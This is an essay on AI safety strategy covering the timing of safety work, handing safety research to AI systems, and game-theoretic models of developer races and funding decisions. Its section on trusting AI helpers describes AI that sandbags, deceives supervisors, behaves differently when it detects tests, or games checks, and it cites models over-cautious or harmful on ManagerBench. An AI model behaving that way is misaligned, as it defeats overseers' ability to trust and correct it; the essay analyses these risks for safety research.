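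Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the models, and concluded that people should prepare for both deadlines and probably do more for the early one. The estimates were so rough that the first model gives 0.12 with everyone's lowest figures and 153 with their highest. He also suspected a social bias against preparing for an early deadline, because if AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, anyone who spends 20 years preparing for that has a 99% chance of looking foolish afterwards.

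By "soon" he means by 2035. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive by then as later can replace 0.22 with 1. With the other estimates unchanged, the two models then give 15 and 3, so both favour the early deadline. The second model favours it whenever the chance of AI by 2035 is above 25%.

A later model, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculates how much a single funder should spend each year on research and on influence to give AGI the best chance of going well. Users can enter their own assumptions.

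Even a project that means to do the safety work itself can leave parts of it for later. One of the outside researchers in the 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy said that the more technical safety research people have done, the later in development they can add safety, and that building it in from the start needs the least research but a lot of persuasion. Yudkowsky thought this held for some components. He was happy to put a well-understood statistical vision system into a Friendly AI, because it only supplies information and makes no decisions. He was much more pessimistic about parts that choose actions, and especially about parts that change the AI itself. On his view, a project can safely postpone work on perception but not on the overall design.

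### Leaving it to AI

The strongest case for waiting is that AI systems may soon do safety research far faster than people can. An hour of human work in 2026 would then be worth very little compared with an hour spent a few years later directing many AI systems.

The idea of using AI systems to help make later ones safe is older than the systems that make it plausible. In a 2009 online debate, a programmer who doubted that self-improving AI was dangerous said that if he changed his mind, he would build AI in stages, starting with systems of low intelligence and crude safeguards, and use each stage to design better safeguards for the next. The "open loop" proposal went further and would have AIs work on the safety proof before anyone let them improve themselves. Christiano described a related method in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. As an AI in training becomes too capable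 for a person to supervise, several copies of the current version act together as the overseer, and "hopefully at each step it remains aligned".

By 2023 this was company policy at OpenAI, whose Superalignment team aimed to build an automated safety researcher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI now hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra sets out her version of the plan. She expects a period, possibly short, when AI can greatly speed up AI research but humans can still control it. A developer would use that period to move AI labour from capability to safety.

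The length of crunch time matters less than how fast the AIs think. Suppose they can do the work of 100,000 safety researchers for six months. That is 50,000 researcher-years, ten times what 1,000 people could do in the five years before. But if each AI thinks only ten times as fast as a person, it can do five years of sequential thought in that time, a quarter of what a theory that takes 20 years would need. To finish the theory, the AIs would have to think 40 times as fast as a person.

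In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why adding more AI researchers may speed up research less than expected. Two teams that do the same research achieve little more than one, so extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Copies of one model also tend to share its biases. A hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr, who thought differently. Experiments also take time, because each step of a training run has to wait for the one before. More chips allow more runs at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten a run.

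Trammell was writing about capability, but these limits could favour safety theory. An AI looking for a proof can think as fast as its hardware allows, while an AI designing its successor has to wait for training runs. Theory would then speed up more than capability, reversing the handicap Yudkowsky described. Empirical safety research wouldn't share this advantage, since it needs training runs too.

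Leaving safety work to AI systems also depends on developers redirecting AI labour to it. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, companies say this is their strategy, but none has committed to redirecting a particular share. Doing so would set them back most when AI labour was most useful for getting ahead.

### Trusting the helper

Wiblin grants that it sounds "a bit crazy" to have an AI you don't trust make sure that the same AI benefits humanity. If the AI has bad goals, it can hold back its best ideas, or design a successor that shares its goals and passes every test. Ruling this out seems to require the same safety theory you were asking the AI to produce.

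Supporters can reply that a research assistant needs much less trust than a superintelligence. It doesn't control factories or weapons. People can limit its access, read what it writes and give the same task to several different models. It only has to be safe enough to do supervised research for a few months, so nobody needs to know how it would behave with unlimited power. If each generation of systems is safe enough to help with the next, the theory can develop alongside them.

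Leaving safety work to later AI systems works if AI becomes useful for safety research before it can deceive its supervisors. The evidence that it will is weak, because the models that showed no sabotage in UK AISI's tests could tell the test scenarios from real use and might behave differently outside them.

The 2009 debate also raised a regress problem. The most important ability of a new version is building the next one, but to test that ability you apparently have to let it build one, which you then have to test in the same way. Another participant suggested instead giving the new version problems that the old version finds difficult but whose solutions it can check. This is a sensible test of competence but a poor test of goals, because an AI could do honest work where somebody can check it and cheat where nobody can.

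Even an honest AI helper can fail, because developers train models partly on human approval, and a model may learn to produce safety arguments that convince people without being right. Suppose AIs write 100 arguments, of which ten are sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones. The reviewers would accept nine sound arguments and 18 flawed ones, so two-thirds of the accepted arguments would be flawed. For 90% of the accepted arguments to be sound, reviewers could accept only about one of the 90 flawed ones.

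Safety researchers don't seem close to that standard. Yudkowsky disagreed with Fox and Sotala about whether imperfect safety methods could work, and people who have read the same arguments still disagree in much the same way. If experts can't agree on whether a human's argument for safety is sound, they will hardly do better with thousands of arguments from a machine.

To improve the checking, a project can mix arguments with known flaws into the pile and count how many its reviewers catch, which at least measures their error rate. It can also reward other AIs for finding mistakes, as in the debate method that Christiano hoped RLHF would lead to. Both methods help most with the kinds of mistake people already know about. A critic that shares the writer's biases will tend to miss what the writer missed, which is Trammell's problem with the hundred Einsteins. The best protection is to ask for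 results in a form that a computer can check, if safety research allows it.

### AI researchers in 2026

AI can now do original research at the highest level, at least in mathematics. In December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that the model constructed a counterexample and that proof-checking programs confirmed a formal version. Two days later, six papers appeared in which an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional spaces. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the main result is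 proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that safety theory was at a disadvantage because it depended on mathematics and insight, which money couldn't speed up. These results bear on his argument because money can now speed up both to a considerable extent.

AI has also become much better at AI research. The nonprofit METR evaluates AI systems partly by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and on coding and optimisation tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

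Better tools don't necessarily speed up progress, so METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers.

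Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that both organisations are unsure how to interpret much of it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to tell by how much. He defended the redactions by saying the details could show other developers how to go faster.

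In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's capability index had risen at a steady rate. But at the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These statements can both be true, since AI could be doing a growing share of the work while the remaining problems get harder, keeping the overall pace steady. The October finding deserves more weight, though, because it is based on measurements, while the November statement is an executive's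 remark in an interview.

The Anthropic figures suggest how AI can greatly speed up some of the work without transforming the overall pace. Staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but suppose it is true of half the work and the other half goes no faster. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8, which is close to what METR measured. Even if AI made the first half instantaneous, the overall speed-up would be only 2 until AI could help with the other half.

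The same calculation is worrying for safety. If AI speeds up only a fifth of safety work by 12 times, safety research as a whole goes 1.2 times as fast. At a speed-up of 1.8, ten years of capability work takes about five and a half years, during which safety researchers complete only about 6.6 years' worth of work. The actual shares are unknown, but METR warns that the index it used measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real gain. Epoch AI similarly cautions in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have accelerated as much.

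The time available for safety checks may also shrink. Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when each model helps build the next one sooner, each round leaves less time to verify that the new model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor.

Researchers still disagree about how quickly AI progress could accelerate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to take over AI research considerably sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that this would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Extra AI labour has already doubled the pace of progress without causing a shortage of computing power for experiments. This rules out the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck, though a shortage could still appear later. Ord told Rob Wiblin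 in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. If Ord is right, people will have much longer to supervise AI researchers than Cotra's crunch time suggests.

### Does safety theory have checkable answers?

Mathematicians had already stated each of the mathematical problems that AI has settled exactly, in some cases decades earlier, and had agreed on what would count as an answer. A computer could then confirm the proof even if nobody trusted the model that wrote it.

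Some safety research is like that. It is a mathematical question whether an agent of a certain kind can approve its own successors without weakening its logic, and today's systems may well be able to answer similar questions that MIRI left open. Some empirical work comes close. A developer can have AIs try thousands of training methods and keep those that reduce misbehaviour on a test, or have them propose explanations of a network and check whether the explanations predict how the network behaves.

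But in both cases somebody has to interpret the answer. A theorem about idealised agents might not apply to a trained network. A method that lowers the score on a blackmail test might only teach the model to recognise such tests, and an AI that searches through thousands of methods is fairly likely to find one that does this. No computer can check whether a formal definition of Friendliness captures what people care about, or whether a model will behave well in a situation unlike any it has met.

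In 2013 Wei Dai expected giving an AI the right goals to be harder than keeping its goals stable, because the first problem seemed more philosophical and the second more technical. He thought humanity had a lot of technical talent it could recruit later, but much less philosophical talent. AI has since added enormously to the supply of technical talent, but it isn't clear that it has added much philosophical talent. Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may close, but progress is difficult to measure on work whose results people struggle to judge.

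A project can leave AI much of the work of proving already stated theorems and running large numbers of well-defined experiments, because this work will probably take much less effort in a few years. Its researchers should start early on choosing definitions, which they can't leave to an AI they don't yet trust. They should also start early on methods for detecting sabotage and judging arguments, because they need these before the AI starts work. Choosing definitions is also the part of safety research most likely to require steps done one after another, because researchers have to propose definitions, find out where they fail and try again.

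## How much safety can a project afford in a race?

Some safety work has to happen early, and it may slow a project down. If a rival finishes first as a result, the careful project's work protects nobody unless the rival uses it. So how much safety work a project can do without being overtaken depends on how much that work slows it down and how far behind its rivals are.

In 2001 Yudkowsky put the extra work at a tenth or less, and thought that ordinary differences in funding and talent would matter more. But a tenth adds six months to five years of work, which can be a lot in a close race. Six months is about how far the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, according to an estimate by one of its researchers in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026).

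Yudkowsky also expected his estimate to fail once computing power became "supersaturated", such as when one machine had a thousand times the power of a human brain. Developers could then use directed evolution, which tries huge numbers of programs and keeps the most successful, instead of working out a design. He thought an evolved AI would be somewhat harder to make Friendly. Evolution would also speed up the rest of development so much that teaching the AI good goals would take most of the programmers' time, and a project that skipped this would finish first. He wrote that humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred, because all of them would have to be careful. If each project has an independent 95% chance of being careful, the chance that all of them are is 60% for ten projects and 0.6% for a hundred.

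Developers build today's networks by using enormous computing power to find programs that nobody designed, though not through evolution. Yudkowsky's exception therefore fits the present race better than his estimate does.

He also considered builders who hold back their AI's self-improvement to keep it under control. A shorter lead over other projects would leave them less time to do this. Twelve years later, a mathematical model described the connection between lead and safety precisely.

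### Two teams and a lead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assumed that each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Building a safe AI first is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

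Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It then gets almost s − Δ on average. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e) × s. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, this limit is 0.4. The follower would need a safety level just under 0.2 to win, and would get 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by staying behind, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. At an enmity of 1, the limit falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from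 60% to 80%.

Two equally capable teams take no precautions at all in this model, and disaster is certain. Yet if both had chosen total safety, each could have expected a payoff of at least 0.5. Putting theory first amounts to insisting on a safety level close to 1, which a team can afford only if its lead is about as large as the enmity. (Whether a team without such a lead should enter the race at all is a separate decision.)

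A team can also be safer and still win if its rivals care less about losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study an agreement to share the winner's profits. If such an agreement cut enmity from 1 to 0.5, a leader with a small lead could be twice as safe.

### More teams and more information

To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Giving up all precautions gains a team only one point, so ability matters more than corner-cutting when µ is large. If n teams know one another's capabilities, the average gap between the best two is µ/(n + 1). As long as µ is no larger than e, the chance of disaster is therefore

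1 − µ / (e × (n + 1)).

They derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know even that. At µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
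| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

More teams make disaster more likely, mainly because the top two are usually closer in capability. Disaster is also more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When capabilities are public, even a very capable leader has to cut corners on safety if a rival is close behind.

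Both results have exceptions. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.25, the chance of disaster is 42% if capabilities are public and 73% if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also slightly reduce the risk when capabilities are private and ability matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to change the number of teams.

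### How much luck matters

In that model the highest score always wins, so equal teams have an overwhelming reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If a team's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows without limit the result approaches Δ/e again.

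Consider two equal teams. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by m × ε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But the team was going to win half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut costs it ε, or ε/2 on average. The gain and the cost balance when s = 2/(m × e). At an enmity of 1, this gives:

| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.2 | Safety that two equal teams choose |
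|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1 |
| 4 | 69% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.2 |
| No luck | 100% | 0 |

So bitter rivals with no lead can still choose total safety if cutting corners would only slightly improve their chance of winning. Decisiveness is also different from the size of the prize. Someone who expects a hard takeoff, and so thinks the winner gets everything, may still believe that a small advantage in speed has little effect on who wins.

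Luck also affects whether public information makes a race more dangerous. In one example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. When m is lower, the race is less decisive and public information is safer, because a team that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble.

They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Americans couldn't check and thought they were far behind, so they built missiles quickly. By 1961 they had 40, while the Soviet Union had four. But the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in full view, and that also set off a race, because the Americans were close enough to catch up. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they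 are a weak test of it.

In one extension, the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. Teams then choose less safety, because each controls only part of the total risk and would share the benefit of its caution with its rival. This version seems closer to AI development, since developers run their strongest systems internally before anyone has won.

### Teams that fall behind

In the models so far, each team chooses its safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to its rival, waits. But if the two are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe version. If it catches up, the shared risk falls because it no longer has to gamble. This is nearly the opposite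 of the 2013 result, in which a tie is the worst case.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state uses a weak version of a technology, with a 5% risk of disaster, because the powerful version has a 30% risk. If research cuts the 30% to 15% and the state decides to switch, the risk it takes triples from 5% to 15%. If research had cut the risk to 4%, switching would have made everyone safer. A project that shares its safety methods with rivals should therefore consider which systems those rivals will then be willing to run.

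Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied teams that copy whatever works for others. Unsafe teams move v times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p. In a short race for a big prize, two safe teams share the prize. Two unsafe teams also share it, v times as quickly, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. The teams are better off safe if 1 > v × (1 − p), or

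p > 1 − 1/v.

However, an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Counting a half prize as 1, a safe team gets 1 against another safe team and 0 against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets 2 and 1, times v × (1 − p). Safe behaviour spreads only if 1 > 3v × (1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, all the teams would do better if they were safe, but they drift into being unsafe anyway. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, safe teams do much better.

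Below 33%, taking the risk is the better choice in the model, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation in that range could do harm. That is reasonable if the worst outcome is a failed project. It is a bad guide when a disaster could kill bystanders, because the model counts only the developers' gains and losses. Even in the version where setbacks are shared, only the teams in the race share them.

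People don't seem to calculate such thresholds. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up people to play a similar game. In each round, players chose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps with a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves increased the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were no safer when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Their opponent's last move mattered much more. In the fullest analysis, of 338 players, an opponent's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe move in the next round by about 1.8.

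Players who were ahead also tended to be safer, but this effect was weaker and was statistically significant only when the researchers accounted for each player's first move. They hadn't planned either analysis in advance, so both findings need repeating. Companies may also behave differently from individuals in a game, though Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes a company that behaved similarly. Pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result.

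### Slowing down together

If rivals can watch each other and respond, a leader can also slow down for as long as the others do, and speed up again if they don't. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, on a scale where the firms' top speed is 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment.

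In the simplest case, the rate of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ. Let a be the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race. If both firms keep level with the threshold, profits grow at g × a and there is no danger. Both prefer this to racing if

λ > (1 − g) × a.

For example, if racing would raise firms' profits by 20% a year and safety research advances half as fast as the firms could, slowing to the pace of safety research reduces their profit growth by 10 percentage points. Slowing down is worthwhile if the rate of disaster is above 10% a year.

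Firms can end up racing even if they prefer restraint. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, and restraint is the only stable outcome when it is high. In between, both are stable, so two firms with identical incentives could either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, which gives a leader a reason to fund safety research that its rival can also use.

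Information about a rival helps here, whereas it usually did harm in the 2013 model. Firms here keep adjusting their choices, so they can use the information to check that the other side is still keeping to the agreement. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. In the 2013 model, a team sets its safety level only once, and it uses information about a close rival to decide how much safety to give up.

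Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much racing speeds up AI development. His model follows three companies from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with computing power doubling every six months. If the companies race, they use half their computing power for capability research and 5% for safety, and the transition takes 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all keep to a common limit on capability research, set to maximise their combined expected gain, the transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%.

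Those figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and from Gan's own assumptions. He also set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to race as fast as he assumed. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how dangerous the real race is, but it is useful for comparing policies. If every company raised its safety share to 25% and kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Slowing down lowers it much more in this model because safety knowledge builds up with time, and extra computing power speeds that up only moderately.

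By Gan's formula, a company that halved its capability research would finish only about four months later, because its computing power keeps growing in the meantime. A leader six months ahead could cut capability research from 50% of its computing power to 19% and still finish at the same time as a rival at full speed. If it gave all the freed computing power to safety, it would have about two and a half times as much safety knowledge when it finished. But even a six-month lead is very small compared with the limit that takes 69 months. To reach that limit, companies would have to cut capability research to about 0.06% of their computing power, which is practically a pause.

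One company's restraint achieves far less, because its rivals slow down only partly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach compatible conclusions with a different model, in which having more firms shifts the industry's resources from safety to speed. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that convincingly commits to moving cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment must be hard to abandon. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but the endorsement alone didn't meet that condition.

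In Gan's model, companies would also slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, so none would gain by rushing. In practice, publication takes time and companies keep some research private, so they would still have some reason to race.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a more limited trade, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the prize is large, the trade works only if the gap between them is the right size.

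### Does safety always cost speed?

Nearly all of these results depend on the assumption that safer teams are slower. In the 2013 model, a team slows down in proportion to its safety level, which ranges from 0 to 1. If raising safety from 0 to 0.5 didn't slow a team at all, even equal teams would have a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, made the price adjustable. Performance rises with the computing power that a developer spends on it. Safety, measured as the odds of avoiding disaster, rises with the computing power spent on safety and is multiplied by

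performance^(−θ).

A positive θ means that more capable systems are harder to make safe, and a negative θ means that they are easier to make safe. At zero, performance doesn't affect how hard a system is to make safe.

Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of computing power, and a developer with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster doubles its spending on both.

| θ | Chance of avoiding disaster after doubling |
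|---|---|
| −1 | 89% |
| 0 | 85% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 74% |

Cheap computing power therefore makes a race safer or more dangerous depending on θ. In 2001, Yudkowsky in effect worried that computing power would help capability much more than safety. Whether it is wise to help a follower catch up also depends on θ. If θ is high, a closer race leads both sides to cut corners, and Jensen and colleagues would usually rather subsidise the more productive developer. A close race does little harm if safety reduces performance only slightly.

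Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI, and it probably differs from one kind of safety work to another. Some safety work clearly improves performance enough to make up for the effort it takes, as learning from human feedback did. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives written reasoning as another example. Models perform better when they reason in steps before answering, and people can monitor the models by reading those steps. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. The developers of this method improved both safety and performance, though other researchers argue that some trade-off between the two is unavoidable.

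The evidence on finished models is less encouraging. *ManagerBench* (2025) gave models decisions in which the most effective option would harm people. Most either chose the harmful option to reach their goal or became so cautious that they were ineffective. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on both counts when there was no limit on its thinking, but still fell far short of ideal. The extra thinking also takes time and computing power.

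Safety measures slow a project most when they require it to wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Drug companies also compete hard, but they seldom do so by lowering safety standards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to approval rules, legal liability and buyers who strongly prefer medicines proven safe. All three are much weaker in AI, where customers find it hard to judge how safe a system is.

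Customers notice if an AI gives false answers or deletes their files, so a racing company has a reason to fix such problems even without a lead. But they can't tell whether a model would resist correction once it was able to, or whether its successor would keep the same goals. Working on those problems gains a company few customers, so this is the safety work for which it most needs a lead or an agreement with its rivals.

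## When is it justified to fund a self-improving AI project that has no safety theory?

A funder who worries about superintelligent AI may get a proposal from a project with able people, a plausible route to self-improving AI and a sincere wish to make it safe, but no safety theory. Because other people are also building AI, the funder has to compare this project with whoever would otherwise finish first. If nobody else were building it, the funder could refuse and wait for a safety theory.

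### The case for funding

The basic argument is that a machine which will "only probably kill us" is better than one which almost certainly will. Legg made this argument to Nesov in 2008, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought a project that had seriously considered safety would already be safer than its competitors, because most AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about AGI safety was nuts, even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades.

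The next year, Legg turned this into a proposal in a blog post on funding safe AGI. He thought the Singularity Institute was relying entirely on one heavily constrained approach and would almost certainly fail. He wanted a parent organisation that worked like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams, dropping those that made no progress and adding new ones. People would develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

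His plan requires somebody to notice serious progress in time, and a team to be willing to shift from speed to safety just when it is winning. The plan also selects teams by their progress, which mostly measures capability. If Yudkowsky was right that safety depends on the whole design, the shift would come too late to help much.

Goertzel and Pitt advised building sooner partly because they hoped for a slow pace. They also wanted working AGI and a theory of its ethics to develop together before there was so much technical infrastructure that people who cared little about ethics could rush ahead by brute force. This second reason was a reasonable argument for funding a small, careful project in 2012. It is much weaker now that companies spend billions of dollars on computing power, because the period before such infrastructure existed is largely over.

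### The funding inequality

A simple inequality, meant only as an illustration, shows how these considerations fit together. Let r be the chance of a good outcome if the funder stays out and others build superintelligence first. Let s be the chance of a good outcome if this project builds it first, and w the chance that it does. Finally, let d be the harm that the project's entry does to everyone else's safety, for instance because they hurry or copy its methods. With funding, the chance of a good outcome is

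w × s + (1 − w) × (r − d).

This is higher than r only if

w > d / (s − r + d).

The money could instead fund, for example, safety research that other developers will use. If that would raise r by b, the project has to beat r + b, and the condition becomes w > (d + b) / (s − r + d). The table assumes that r is 10%, d is 2 percentage points and b is 1 percentage point.

| Chance of a good outcome if the project is first (s) | Chance of being first it needs | Chance it needs if the money has another use |
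|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Never enough | Never enough |
| 11% | 67% | Never enough |
| 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 20% | 17% | 25% |
| 50% | 5% | 7% |

A project that is only slightly safer than its rivals therefore needs to be the clear favourite to justify funding. A small safety advantage supports Legg's preference for one machine over another, but it doesn't show that funding another competitor is a good idea. His preference compares only s and r, while a funder also has to consider w and d.

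We can also write the condition without the alternative use as

s − r > d × (1 − w)/w.

To justify funding, the project's safety advantage has to be larger than the harm it does multiplied by the odds against its winning. If the project does 2 points of harm and the odds are 5 to 1 against it, its advantage has to be more than 10 points. At 99 to 1 against, the advantage would have to be more than 198 points, which is impossible.

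If a project could either raise or lower the world's chance of survival, the size of the stakes doesn't affect whether to fund it, because the stakes multiply the harm as well as the benefit and cancel out. A funder who considers only the benefit might think that a tiny chance of saving the world justifies almost any project. This reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which an enormous payoff outweighs any small probability. One commenter in 2008 compared the argument for Friendly AI with that wager.

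Legg's plan for several teams can look better or worse than a single project, depending on s, the chance of a good outcome if a funded team wins. Suppose each team has a 5% chance of being first and lowers the chance of a good outcome if another project wins by half a percentage point. If s is 20%, one team raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 10% to only 10.03%, while ten teams raise it to 12.5%. Ten teams do more than ten times as much good because the harm to other projects' safety matters only if those projects win, and with ten funded teams they win only half the time. But if s is 11%, one team lowers the overall chance to 9.6% and ten lower it to 8%. Funding more teams therefore makes it more important to estimate s correctly.

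### What would show that a project can win?

Economist Robin Hanson asked how an investor should judge an imaginary company, UberTool, in a 2008 blog post called "Fund UberTool?", which opens *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). UberTool has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to spend millions of dollars improving them, sell a few minor patents along the way and keep the important advances to itself. It will emerge from secrecy only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries.

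Hanson noted that even a tiny chance that a self-improving AI project will succeed might be enough to attract an investor. But it is unclear what evidence would establish even a tiny chance. Tools help to improve other tools all the time, and these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

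Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he thought farming was too low a standard. He would also be suspicious of an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan wouldn't think in those terms.

Hanson's best real example was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, then led a skilled team that did it for years. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart understood what computers could do long before most people, and his team used its own tools to build better ones. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands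 of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

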